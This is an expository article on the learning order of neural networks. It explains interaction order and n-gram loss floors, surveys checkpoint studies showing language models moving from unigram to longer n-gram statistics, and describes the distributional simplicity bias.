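# Why neural networks learn low-order token interactions before higher-order ones

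## What it means for a statistical pattern to be low or high order

A language model's predictions resemble plain word frequencies early in pretraining, the initial phase of training on a large body of text. They then come to resemble the statistics of word pairs, and later those of longer sequences. Chang and Bergen's *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) traced the shift from single-word frequencies to word-pair statistics, and *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) found that larger models go further towards the statistics of longer sequences than smaller ones do.

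### Prediction, loss and attention

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In next-token prediction, the model receives the text so far and assigns each vocabulary entry a probability of being the next token. In masked-token prediction, the training program hides one token in a passage, and the model uses the context on both sides to assign each vocabulary entry a probability of being the hidden token.

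Both tasks are scored with the cross-entropy loss, which is the average, over many predictions, of minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that occurred. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. Assigning the correct token a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, a probability of 1/8 gives 3 bits, and a probability of 1 gives 0 bits.

Training lowers this loss by gradient steps. In each step, the program computes the loss on a batch of text and calculates how slightly increasing each weight (an adjustable number in the network) individually would change the loss. It then changes all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Pretraining repeats this many thousands of times.

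Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector of numbers at each position in the text, and each layer adds to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the architecture in terms of this running sum, called the residual stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the vector after a layer as the vector before it plus an attention term and a feed-forward term. The feed-forward part works on one position at a time. Attention takes a weighted average of information from other positions, and it is the only kind of layer that combines different tokens, as *Large Language Models for Mathematicians* (2023) notes. The network converts the final vector into one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function then exponentiates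 the logits and rescales them into probabilities, so adding a constant to one logit multiplies that token's odds by a fixed factor.

### N-gram predictors and the floor on the loss

The simplest predictors need no neural network. A unigram predictor ignores the context and always outputs the overall token frequencies. A bigram predictor looks up the previous token in a table of what tends to follow it. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and an n-gram predictor uses the n−1 tokens before the one it predicts. The tables grow quickly with n. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a bigram table has 2.5 billion entries and a trigram table has 125 trillion.

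However good the predictor, a limited context sets a limit on its loss. This limit is the conditional entropy,

$$H_n = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)\right],$$

where P stands for the true probabilities in the text and n for the number of previous tokens in use. The loss of any predictor with that context equals H_n plus a penalty for the mismatch between its probabilities and the true ones, and the penalty is never negative. H_0 is thus the floor for a unigram predictor, H_1 for a bigram predictor and H_2 for a trigram predictor. (Some papers count differently: Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, use "n-gram loss" for a prediction from n previous tokens, one more than the usual convention.)

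In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon calculated the lowest average number of bits per letter needed to predict English text from short contexts. A uniform guess among 26 letters takes 4.70 bits. Using letter frequencies lowers this to 4.14, using the previous letter lowers it to 3.56, and using the previous two lowers it to about 3.3. The last figure is rougher because the available trigram tables left out triples that straddle two words. From experiments in which people guessed the next letter, Shannon estimated that contexts of up to 100 letters reduce the entropy to roughly 1 bit. More than half of the total reduction therefore comes from context beyond the trigram, although each additional letter contributes only a little. For modern tokens, *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) reports corresponding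 minimums of 2.89 bits per byte for unigrams and 2.04 for bigrams on the Pile, a large public training corpus.

### Interaction order

A fall from H_1 to H_2 means that a second context token helps prediction, but it does not show whether the two tokens act separately or only in combination. This distinction matters a great deal for theories of learning order.

Suppose a text consists of three-token strings in which the first two tokens, a and b, are independent fair coin flips, 0 or 1. The third token, c, is their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if a and b differ and 0 if they match. Only the strings 000, 011, 101 and 110 occur, each a quarter of the time. With no context, c has an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy is still 1 bit if only a or only b is known, because c is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, but it falls to 0 bits if both are known.

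Adding separate evidence from a and b does not help either. Suppose a predictor's log-odds for c = 1 have the form s(a, b) = f(a) + g(b). Then s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0) for any f and g. The predictions are all correct only if both terms on the left are negative and both on the right are positive, which is impossible because the two sums are equal. Since the loss is convex in s, this predictor minimizes it by setting s to zero everywhere, which gives a loss of one full bit.

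Under a second rule, a and b are still coin flips, but each multiplies the odds of c = 1 by 3 if it is 1 and divides them by 3 if it is 0. Each token therefore adds or subtracts a fixed amount in the logits. The probability that c = 1 is 0.9 after 11 (odds of 9 to 1), 0.1 after 00, and 0.5 after 01 or 10, where the two effects cancel. A bigram predictor uses only b, so the best it can do is predict 0.7 when b is 1 and 0.3 when b is 0. The table gives the resulting entropies, along with those for a third rule, AND, under which c is 1 only if a and b are both 1.

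| Rule for the third token | No context | One earlier token | Both earlier tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Additive | 1 bit | 0.88 bits | 0.73 bits |
| AND | 0.81 bits | 0.50 bits | 0 bits |

Under the additive rule, a trigram table predicts better than any bigram table, even though no part of the rule depends on a and b jointly. A predictor can reproduce the rule exactly by adding logits from two pair tables, one linking a to c and the other linking b to c. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the two pair tables have 5 billion entries in total, while the full trigram table has 125 trillion.

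The general form makes the distinction precise. Write the logit for a candidate token c as

$$z_c = \beta_c + \sum_j u_j(c, x_j) + \sum_{j<k} v_{jk}(c, x_j, x_k) + \dots$$

The interaction order, or degree, is the number of tokens in the largest term that no combination of smaller terms can replace, counting the predicted token itself. The u terms and the additive rule have order two, while the v terms and XOR have order three. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) relies on a correspondence between the form of the logits and the interaction order. Purely additive logits match the conditional probabilities of a distribution whose tokens interact only in pairs, while a product of two context tokens inside the logits matches a three-way interaction.

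In *Network information and connected correlations* (2003), Schneidman, Still and colleagues define order without using logits. They take the frequencies of all pairs of values and construct the most random distribution with those same pair frequencies. If the real distribution has less entropy than this one, the difference measures the dependence that pairs cannot account for. In the XOR text every pair of values is equally common, so the constructed distribution is three independent coin flips, with 3 bits of entropy. The real text has 2 bits, so its one bit of dependence is entirely three-way. For AND, the dependence totals 0.81 bits and is entirely pairwise. *On the sufficiency of pairwise interactions in maximum entropy models* (2015) also classifies XOR as three-way and OR, which is AND with the values swapped, as pairwise.

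With AND, either input alone removes 0.31 bits of uncertainty about c, but the two together remove 0.81, well above the sum. Information theorists use the term "synergy" for structure that appears only when several variables are considered together. Synergy does not imply high interaction order, because models with only pairwise interactions can still show some of it, as Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Dark Matter*.

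Real words raise the same ambiguity. In *Information-theoretical analysis of the statistical dependencies among three variables*, Hernández, Zanette and Samengo (2015) note that "cell" suggests "phone" or "prisoner", and "wax" suggests "ear" or "candle", but together they suggest "bee". Additive logits could produce this without a three-way interaction, because "bee" gets a boost from both words and its rivals from only one. To measure how much of the dependence among words is three-way, Hernández and colleagues split Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and a book by Bertrand Russell into 512 passages each, recorded which of 400 mid-frequency words each passage contained, and applied a maximum-entropy test like the one above to triples of words. On average, 11% of the dependence within a triple was three-way in one book and 13% in the other. The clearest case in Darwin was "america", "south"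 and "north", which tend to appear two at a time, a pattern somewhat like XOR. These figures are only a rough guide to next-token prediction, because they measure which words share a passage and exclude common grammatical words.

Order also depends on which variables are included. Hernández and colleagues suspect that most of the three-way dependence they found comes from unrecorded topics. If the data included a label for the part of the world that Darwin is describing, pairwise links to that label might explain the "america" triple. Removing a variable can likewise raise the order. If a fourth token d in the XOR text repeats the exclusive-or of a and b, a predictor with access to c can copy it, which is a pairwise rule, but a predictor without access to c needs both a and b.

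### Distance and strength

Context distance is the number of positions between the predicted token and the token that helps to predict it. It does not determine interaction order. If "dragon" in a story makes "fire" more likely fifty tokens later, the distance is fifty but the order is two, because only two tokens interact. An n-gram table would need a window of 51 tokens to record the link, and almost every context in that table would be unique. An attention layer can connect the two positions directly. The XOR rule has order three even though all its tokens are side by side. In Darwin's book, Hernández and colleagues found that the strongest pairwise link was between "male" and "female". Knowing whether one word appears in a 295-word passage gives 0.24 bits of information about whether the other does.

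Strength is how much a dependency changes the prediction, and it can vary while order and distance stay fixed. If c follows the XOR rule only 90% of the time, knowing both earlier tokens lowers the loss on c by 0.53 bits. At 60%, it lowers the loss by 0.03 bits. The interaction is three-way in both cases, and knowing only one earlier token does not lower the loss at all. The reduction at 90% is over four times what a single context token gives under the additive rule, so a high-order pattern can be stronger than a low-order one. Frequency also matters, because the loss is an average over the whole text. A perfect XOR rule that applies to one token in a thousand lowers the average loss by a thousandth of a bit.

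Papers define "order" in different ways. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), for example, defines the order of an interaction between two variables as the amount of surrounding context present during measurement, so a single pair has both low-order and high-order interactions.

### Moments and cumulants

Some of the theories describe the data through averages instead of entropies. A moment is the average of a product of variables, and its order is the number of factors. For token sequences the moments are n-gram frequencies in another notation, as Belrose and colleagues proved. A cumulant is what remains of a moment after one subtracts everything that lower-order averages already fix. For two variables it is the covariance, E[ab] − E[a]E[b]. For three it is

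$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}[abc] - \mathbb{E}[a]\,\mathbb{E}[bc] - \mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[ac] - \mathbb{E}[c]\,\mathbb{E}[ab] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[a]\,\mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[c].$$

In both the XOR text and three independent coin flips, each token averages 1/2 and each product of two tokens averages 1/4. For the independent flips, the triple product averages 1/8, so the cumulant is 1/8 − 3/8 + 2/8 = 0. In the XOR text, the string 111 never occurs, so the triple product averages 0 and the cumulant is −1/8. The cumulant is therefore nonzero only for the XOR text, where the tokens are dependent, while the third moment is nonzero only for the independent flips. If the tokens take the values −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, the third moment equals the cumulant in both cases because the single and pair averages are all zero, and the triple product in the XOR text is always −1.

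Cumulants are still only a rough stand-in for interaction order. The AND rule, whose dependence is entirely pairwise, has a third cumulant of 1/16.

### Why the sequence needs explaining

The training data contains all of these statistics from the first gradient step. A program that counts tokens could fill the unigram, bigram and trigram tables in a single pass through the corpus. The trigram table already contains the other two, because summing its counts over the first token gives the pair counts. A network has access to the same text and could lower its loss by using any of these patterns, so their presence in the data doesn't explain why it learns them at different times.

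Observing a language model learn word frequencies, then word pairs, then longer sequences cannot show what causes this progression, because the possible causes overlap in ordinary text. Cagnetta and colleagues measured correlations between pairs of tokens in children's stories and Wikipedia articles, and found that the strongest correlation falls by nearly half each time the distance between the tokens doubles, at least up to about thirty tokens. Hernández and colleagues found that three-way dependence is on average weaker than pairwise dependence in the two books they analysed. A network that learned the strongest or nearest patterns first would therefore look much like one that learned the lowest-order patterns first.

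## The order of learning seen in real language models

The evidence that language models learn shorter n-gram statistics before longer ones comes from checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at different points in training. Researchers run each checkpoint on the same text and compare its predictions with those of n-gram predictors. The main studies agree closely on the order, but they show less about what a model learns at each stage, because n-gram predictors of different lengths make many of the same predictions.

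### From word frequencies to word pairs

For *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen trained four models on books and Wikipedia articles. Two were transformers with just under 110 million weights each, a GPT-2 that predicts the next token and a BERT that predicts masked tokens. The other two were LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. One LSTM had 37 million weights and read only left to right, and the other had 51 million and read in both directions. Chang and Bergen trained each model for a million steps and tested it at about 200 of them.

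The study mainly looked at when models learn particular words, and word frequency alone accounted for over 90% of the variation in that timing. The loss on a word started at the level of random guessing, then in many cases moved towards the level expected from predicting the word by its overall frequency alone. For a rare word such as "lollipop", the loss therefore rose before it fell.

Chang and Bergen tested whether this held for whole predictions by measuring the mismatch penalty from the previous section, usually called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. On 16,000 test sequences, the predictions of all four models approached the unigram distribution early in training, then moved away from it towards the bigram distribution, and later moved away from that too. The transformers had no built-in bias towards adjacent tokens, since their position information started out as random vectors.

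Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, extended the comparison to 5-grams. They trained a GPT-2 with 124 million weights five times on English web text, changing the starting weights and data order each time, and saved 222 checkpoints per run. At each checkpoint they recorded the loss on the same million tokens and correlated it with the losses of n-gram predictors. The correlation with the unigram predictor peaked near step 1,000, after about 33 million tokens of training. The correlations with 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram predictors peaked later, in that order.

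The text these models generated changed in a similar way. At step 100, 99.8% of the output tokens were "the", a comma or a full stop. By step 1,000 the models were repeating short phrases, and 86.5% of their completions contained "of the first". By step 10,000 most completions were coherent sentences. However, the early samples exaggerate the effect because Chang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.3. This raises every probability to the power of 3.3 before rescaling, so a token ten times as common as another becomes about 2,000 times as likely to appear. Even a model that matched word frequencies perfectly would have produced little except the most common tokens.

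The five runs were also most similar to one another almost exactly when they best matched the unigram predictor. Their similarity then fell slowly, reached a low near the 5-gram peak, and rose for the rest of training. The correlation between runs was still above 0.95 at that low.

### Testing Pythia on text made from n-gram tables

Belrose and colleagues reversed the comparison by generating artificial text from n-gram tables and measuring how well real language models predicted it. In their bigram text, for example, each token depends only on the one before it, with the probabilities found in the Pile, so adjacent tokens look natural together but longer stretches don't make sense. They computed the unigram and bigram tables from the whole Pile and the 3-gram and 4-gram tables from a subset. Each artificial sequence was 2,049 tokens long.

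A model does best on bigram text when it predicts as a bigram table would. If it has learned to use longer contexts, it may do worse, because tokens further back help predict the next token in real text but not in bigram text.

The tests used the Pythia models, a family of transformers with 14 million to 12 billion weights. The research group EleutherAI trained them on the Pile and released checkpoints from very early in training. On both unigram and bigram text, the loss fell steeply to a low point between steps 64 and 256. It then rose, by less than it had fallen, until about step 1,024, then fell again. The low point came earlier for unigram text. Pythia's training lasts 143,000 steps of about 2 million tokens each, so the low points came after roughly 130 to 500 million tokens, and the rise ended before training was 1% complete.

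Belrose and colleagues attribute the second fall to in-context learning, in which a model uses evidence from earlier in the current input to improve its later predictions. A long stretch of bigram text gives the model plenty of evidence that only the previous token matters. If the model uses this evidence, its loss should decline over the course of a sequence. In the 12-billion-weight model, the loss was level across positions at early checkpoints. On unigram text, some decline along the sequence appeared by step 1,000 and more after step 8,000. On bigram text, the decline appeared only after step 8,000, which is rather late to explain a turn near step 1,024. They examined only six checkpoints for this, and they describe the evidence as correlational.

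Loss on 3-gram and 4-gram text never rose, although the 3-gram loss levelled off around the time the unigram and bigram losses were rising. The experiment therefore clearly shows unigram and bigram stages but only hints at a trigram stage. One possible reason is that text from longer n-grams is similar enough to real text that relying on longer contexts does little harm.

The curves barely changed between training runs with different random seeds. Belrose and colleagues used ten seeds for the 14-, 70- and 160-million-weight models and five for the 410-million-weight model. They also retrained two small models with a much longer warm-up, the initial period in which the size of the training steps gradually increases, but this had no consistent effect on the shape of the curves. In the smaller models, the loss on artificial text rose again late in training. Belrose and colleagues speculate that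 more sophisticated patterns displace the early n-gram statistics when a model has little capacity.

### The same order across architectures

The widest comparison is *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, by Michaelov, Levy and Bergen. They tested 1,418 model instances, each a checkpoint from a particular training run. These included Pythia models of every size from 14 million to 12 billion weights and GPT-2 models with 117 million and 345 million weights.

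They also trained 18 small models, six each of the Pythia transformer, Mamba and RWKV architectures. Mamba and RWKV carry a summary of the text forward from token to token, as an LSTM does, instead of using standard attention. All 18 models used the same vocabulary, and each transformer had a Mamba and an RWKV counterpart trained on the same text in the same order.

The test used one word from each of about 78,000 web sentences, none of which appeared in the models' training data. Michaelov and colleagues correlated each model's log-probability for the word with the log-probability from n-gram predictors, for n from 1 to 5. During training, the correlations peaked in order of increasing n in every family of models. As the models' predictions moved towards those of longer n-grams, they moved away from those of shorter ones. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of any two of the 18 models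 at the same step had a correlation of at least 0.93, even across the three architectures. Models without attention go through the same sequence, which limits how much of it attention can explain.

The timing of the stages was less regular than their order. Larger Pythia models generally went through the stages earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of the two GPT-2 sizes went through them later. The amount of training text doesn't determine the timing either. The models that Michaelov and colleagues trained, like the GPT-2 models, processed about 0.5 million tokens per step, a quarter as many as Pythia, yet they generally reached each stage in fewer steps. In Chang and colleagues' GPT-2 runs, similarity to unigrams peaked after 33 million tokens, whereas Pythia took several times as many.

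### What similarity to an n-gram predictor can show

N-gram predictors of different lengths overlap, because a word that is common overall also tends to be fairly likely after any particular word. A model can therefore become more similar to a bigram predictor without having learned anything about pairs. Suppose a model ignores its context and always outputs the same probabilities p. Writing D for the KL divergence, and averaging over previous tokens,

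$$\mathbb{E}\left[D(P_{\text{bigram}} \,\|\, p)\right] = D(P_{\text{unigram}} \,\|\, p) + (H_0 - H_1).$$

The left-hand side is, by definition, the model's average loss minus the bigram floor, H_1. Since p ignores the context, its average loss depends only on word frequencies and equals H_0 plus the divergence from the unigram distribution. Subtracting H_1 gives the formula. The term in brackets is fixed by the data, so reducing the divergence from the unigram distribution reduces the divergence from the bigram distribution by the same amount. The same holds for longer n-grams, with a different constant.

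Chang and Bergen recognized this problem. In their data, the average divergence between the bigram and unigram distributions was 3.86 bits for the left-to-right models and 5.88 bits for the models that read in both directions, where the bigram predictor used the neighbours on both sides. Early in training, the models came to within about these distances of the bigram distribution, so Chang and Bergen concluded that this early approach was mostly unigram learning. They inferred a separate bigram stage because the models then kept approaching the bigram distribution while moving away from the unigram one. According to the formula, a model that ignores its context cannot do this, because its two divergences rise and fall together.

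Correlations are hard to interpret when predictors overlap, so Michaelov and colleagues fitted a regression that explains a model's log-probabilities using unigram log-probabilities, 5-gram log-probabilities, and a measure of how close the word is in meaning to its context. Each coefficient reflects what one predictor adds to the others. In the first phase of training, the unigram coefficient rose to its peak while the 5-gram coefficient fell slightly below zero. The unigram coefficient then fell and the 5-gram coefficient rose sharply, until both levelled off.

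At the unigram peak, the regression explained 86% to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions. This is strong evidence that models at this stage are close to being frequency predictors, not just closer than at other times. The regression explained less of the variation later, but never less than 50%, even in the largest models. The unigram coefficient also stayed positive, so trained models still give common words more probability than the 5-gram statistics alone would suggest.

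The regression is less helpful for the later stages because it leaves out 2-, 3- and 4-grams, so it cannot distinguish a bigram stage from a trigram stage. Many of the 5-gram scores are also based on shorter runs, because new test sentences often contain five-word runs that never occur in the training corpus. For these, the method uses the score for the last four words multiplied by 0.4, and it keeps shortening the run until it finds a match.

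A more exact separation comes from Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. They split the trigram log-probability of a token c, which follows a and then b, into a unigram part and the amounts that each earlier token adds:

$$\log P(c \mid a, b) = \log P(c) + \mathrm{PMI}(c; b) + \mathrm{PMI}(c; a \mid b).$$

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the change in a token's log-probability from knowing another token. Suppose a word has a probability of 1/1,024 overall, 1/64 given the previous word, and 1/16 given the previous two. In base-2 logarithms, the unigram part is −10, the previous word adds 4, and the word before that adds 2, which gives a log-probability of −4.

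Wang and colleagues then trained probes, which are linear functions that predict a quantity from a model's internal vectors, at 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. They scored the probes on n-grams that were not in the probes' training data. For the fully trained models, the table gives the share of variation (R²) that the probe explains at the best layer.

| Quantity that the probe predicts | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
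|---|---|---|
| Unigram log-probability | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Bigram log-probability | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Amount added by the previous token | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Trigram log-probability | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Amount added by the token before that | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The probes predict trigram log-probability well but recover very little of the part that is specific to trigrams, so most of the score must come from the unigram and bigram parts. Any correlation between a model's predictions and trigram probabilities could be inflated in the same way. Despite the low scores in the last row, the models may store trigram-specific information in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Estimates of the trigram-specific part are also rough for rare trigrams, which could lower the scores.

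In the same study, the predictions of the 410-million-weight model came closest to the unigram distribution at step 256, and those of the 1-billion-weight model at step 128, in line with the results of Belrose and colleagues. The predictions then diverged from it again, but the probes could still read word frequencies from the internal vectors about as well as before, so the models had not lost that information. Any model that uses context has to depart from the unigram distribution, even if it retains the word frequencies.

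Wang and colleagues also measured how strongly the loss gradients align with a probe's directions, compared with those of a control probe trained on random labels. For unigrams, bigrams and trigrams, this alignment reached its first peak in both models before the predictions came closest to the corresponding n-gram distribution. The alignment for the amount that the second-last token adds stayed close to zero throughout the larger model's training.

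None of these measurements isolates interaction order. A trigram table captures both the additive rule and the XOR rule from the previous section, so a model's growing similarity to trigrams could come from either kind of pattern. N-gram tables also tie the number of context tokens to their distance, because each added token is one position further back. Belrose and colleagues left out skip-grams, which are patterns with a gap such as "the … dog", because they would have taken too much memory and storage.

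The experiments thus show that models learn in order of context length, starting with word frequencies, then the influence of the adjacent token, and then the influence of longer windows. Rende and colleagues used synthetic versions of a dataset of children's stories to study a separate question, whether models learn three-way interactions later than pairwise ones at the same distance.

### Sizes tested and newer checkpoints

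The n-gram comparisons cover transformers with 14 million to 12 billion weights, but the LSTM, Mamba and RWKV models all have fewer than 170 million. Michaelov and colleagues trained their Mamba and RWKV models on only about 2 billion tokens. All the transformers with more than 345 million weights are Pythia models, which date from 2023.

Newer open models offer larger sizes but fewer early checkpoints. The most useful are the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses a special release of early checkpoints from the 1-billion-weight OLMo-2, saved every 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, up to step 36,000. In Pythia, the losses on unigram and bigram text had already reached their low points and finished rising by about 2 billion tokens, so the first OLMo-2 checkpoint after the start of training may miss both stages. The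 OLMo-3 checkpoints in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) also jump from step 0 to step 1,000. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares several model families at intervals of roughly 20 billion tokens, which suits its study of later abilities but is far too coarse to show these early stages.

Studies of these newer models have also measured things other than how closely predictions match an n-gram table. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) follows OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion weights from step 1,000 onwards. It examines how they compare entities, such as two countries by area, and whether they pass through a phase of relying on how often the names occur. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) uses n-grams to measure how much information the internal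 vectors of the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 carry about nearby tokens. To repeat the Pythia experiment on a current model, researchers would probably need checkpoints every few dozen steps at the very start of training.

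## The distributional simplicity bias

Image classifiers also learn to use simple statistics before complicated ones, and the best-known conjecture about this order comes from research on them. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, proposed that any model with adjustable weights, when trained to sort inputs into classes, first relies on low-order statistics of those inputs and only later takes higher-order ones into account. They called this the distributional simplicity bias. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of taking gradient steps on small random batches of data.)

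For images, the first-order statistics are the average brightness of each pixel in each class, and the second-order statistics are the covariances between pairs of pixels. Next-token prediction is a classification task too, with the context as the input and each vocabulary entry as a class. The conjecture therefore covers language models, although Refinetti and colleagues tested it only on images and artificial data.

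### Deriving the order for a single neuron

Refinetti and colleagues derived the order mathematically for the smallest possible network, a single neuron. Its training data have two equally common classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. Each input x is a list of numbers. The first two are the coordinates of a random point in the rectangle for its class, and the rest are Gaussian noise. A straight line can separate the two rectangles. Every coordinate averages zero over the two classes combined.

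The neuron multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results to get λ = w·x (leaving out a constant scale factor), and outputs σ(λ), where σ is a fixed S-shaped function. Its loss is the squared error (σ(λ) − y)². Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps, the weights change as

$$\dot w \propto \mathbb{E}\big[(y - \sigma(\lambda))\,\sigma'(\lambda)\,x\big].$$

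Writing σ′(λ) and σ(λ)σ′(λ) as power series in λ, with coefficients a₀, a₁, … and g₀, g₁, …, turns this into

$$\dot w \propto \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \Big( a_k\,\mathbb{E}[y\,\lambda^k x] - g_k\,\mathbb{E}[\lambda^k x] \Big).$$

Since λ is a weighted sum of coordinates, λᵏx consists of products of k+1 coordinates. The k = 0 term therefore depends on first moments, the k = 1 term on second moments, and so on. Each term has one more factor of λ than the one before it, so later terms contribute less as long as λ is small.

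At k = 0, the average of x is zero, so only the part with the label remains. This part is proportional to m, the difference between the average inputs of the two classes, so the weights grow in the direction of m. The neuron then assigns a point to the class whose average is closer.

At k = 1, the covariance matrix Σ enters. Both classes have the same covariances here, so the part with the label cancels, and the weights settle where g₁Cw = a₀m/2. C is the second moment of all the inputs taken together, which equals Σ + mmᵀ/4. Since mmᵀw always points along m, the solution is

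$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1} m.$$

Statisticians call this Fisher's linear discriminant. Suppose the class averages differ by the same amount in two uncorrelated coordinates, but within each class the first coordinate has nine times the variance of the second. The difference of averages weights the two coordinates equally, whereas the discriminant gives the second nine times the weight of the first because it separates the classes more reliably.

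The k = 2 term contains third moments but leaves the direction of the weights unchanged. This is specific to the dataset, whose rectangles are symmetrical and have equal covariances, so their third moments follow from m and C. If the classes had skewed distributions, third cumulants could already matter in this term.

At k = 3, fourth moments appear. Part of them follows from the averages and covariances, and that part again leaves the direction unchanged. The remainder is K, the fourth cumulant within the classes. When K is small, the weights settle near

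$$w \approx w_1 + c\,\Sigma^{-1} K(w_1, w_1, w_1),$$

where w₁ is the linear discriminant, c is a small constant, and K(w₁, w₁, w₁) is the vector that results from multiplying K by w₁ three times. When Refinetti and colleagues calculated this correction, it turned the boundary towards the line that separates the rectangles perfectly. Using the full fourth moment instead of the cumulant gave a correction in the wrong direction.

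A Gaussian's cumulants beyond the second are all zero, so K would be zero if the classes were Gaussian. A uniform distribution with a variance of 1 has a fourth moment of 1.8, compared with 3 for a Gaussian, which makes its fourth cumulant −1.2. This is negative because the uniform distribution has no tails. The rectangles don't overlap, but Gaussians with the same means and covariances would, and the neuron needs the fourth cumulant to take advantage of this separation.

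The simulated neuron went through these stages in order. Refinetti and colleagues also trained neurons on two Gaussian versions of the data, one that kept only the class averages and one that also kept the covariances, and tested them on the rectangles. At first, both performed as well as the original neuron. The neuron trained on the first version stopped improving at the accuracy of the k = 0 solution, and the neuron trained on the second stopped at the accuracy of the linear discriminant.

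Even in this case, the series is only a rough guide, because the simulated neuron started with values of λ around 1 in size, which made the later terms non-negligible. Refinetti and colleagues also acknowledge that the derivation does not readily extend even to two-layer networks. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, compare the derivation to calculations in quantum field theory, where physicists also start from a Gaussian description and add corrections for higher-order correlations.

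### Simple statistics and simple functions

The neuron remains a linear classifier throughout training, which changes only the angle of its straight boundary. The distributional simplicity bias therefore concerns which statistics of the data shape the weights, not how complex a function the network computes. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) describes a change in the function's complexity, in which a linear classifier accounts for most of a network's performance early in training and the network then becomes more complex.

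The neuron also shows that the order of a statistic differs from the order of an interaction. λ is a sum of separate contributions from each coordinate, like the logits under the additive rule described earlier, so the neuron could never learn XOR. Yet its final weights depend on a fourth cumulant. A network can therefore use high-order statistics to improve a low-order rule.

Neural networks also have a spectral bias, meaning they tend to fit the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a network to reproduce a sum of sine waves. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the highest frequency had ten times the amplitude of the lowest.

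In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) separated the two biases by training a small network to tell images of cotton from images of lace. Any image is a sum of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase, which sets where its peaks fall. In textures that look much the same everywhere, the amplitudes determine the covariances between pixels, and the phases carry only higher-order correlations. Ricci and colleagues swapped the phases between the two classes in the test images. Early in training, the network did about as well on these images as on the originals, and the swap hurt its performance only later. The network therefore learned to use amplitudes before phases, which is a different order from learning low frequencies before high ones.

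The two biases could still have a common cause. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, suggest that networks may favour patterns that are unusually common in their training data, and that natural data happen to be rich in low-order statistics and low frequencies. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) offers some support for this, tracing spectral bias to the directions in which the data vary most. On one toy dataset, shifting the frequencies used to encode the inputs made a network learn frequencies near the shift before lower ones.

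### Training on clones of real images

For larger networks, Refinetti and colleagues ran an experiment instead of a derivation. They trained a ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Starting from the same weights each time, they also trained it separately on three clones, synthetic datasets that keep some of CIFAR-10's statistics. They then tested every version on real photographs.

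| Training data | What the clone keeps | Steps with the same accuracy as training on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian per class | Average and covariances of each class | About 50 |
| Images from ten generative networks, one per class | Averages, covariances and some higher-order statistics | About 1,000 |
| Images from a diffusion model, a more accurate type of image generator | A closer imitation of the photographs | About 2,000 |

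At 128 images per step, the first 50 steps cover 6,400 images, about an eighth of the training set. Up to that point, everything in the photographs beyond the averages and covariances made no visible difference to accuracy. This is good evidence for the first part of the conjecture, but two networks with the same accuracy can make different mistakes, and Refinetti and colleagues call for finer comparisons.

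The other two clones test the conjecture less directly because they do not stop at a particular order. Ideally, a third clone would match the first three cumulants and set the rest to zero, but no such distribution exists, because any distribution that is neither constant nor Gaussian has infinitely many nonzero cumulants. The results at 1,000 and 2,000 steps therefore show that finer details become useful later in training, but not that the network learns third-order statistics before fourth-order ones.

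The conjecture also seems too coarse. The artificial images probably don't have exactly the same third and fourth cumulants as the photographs. If a network started using those cumulants in full as soon as it moved beyond covariances, its accuracy should soon depend on which dataset it was trained on. But the accuracy curves stayed together much longer, so Refinetti and colleagues infer that networks at this stage use only part of the information in the higher cumulants.

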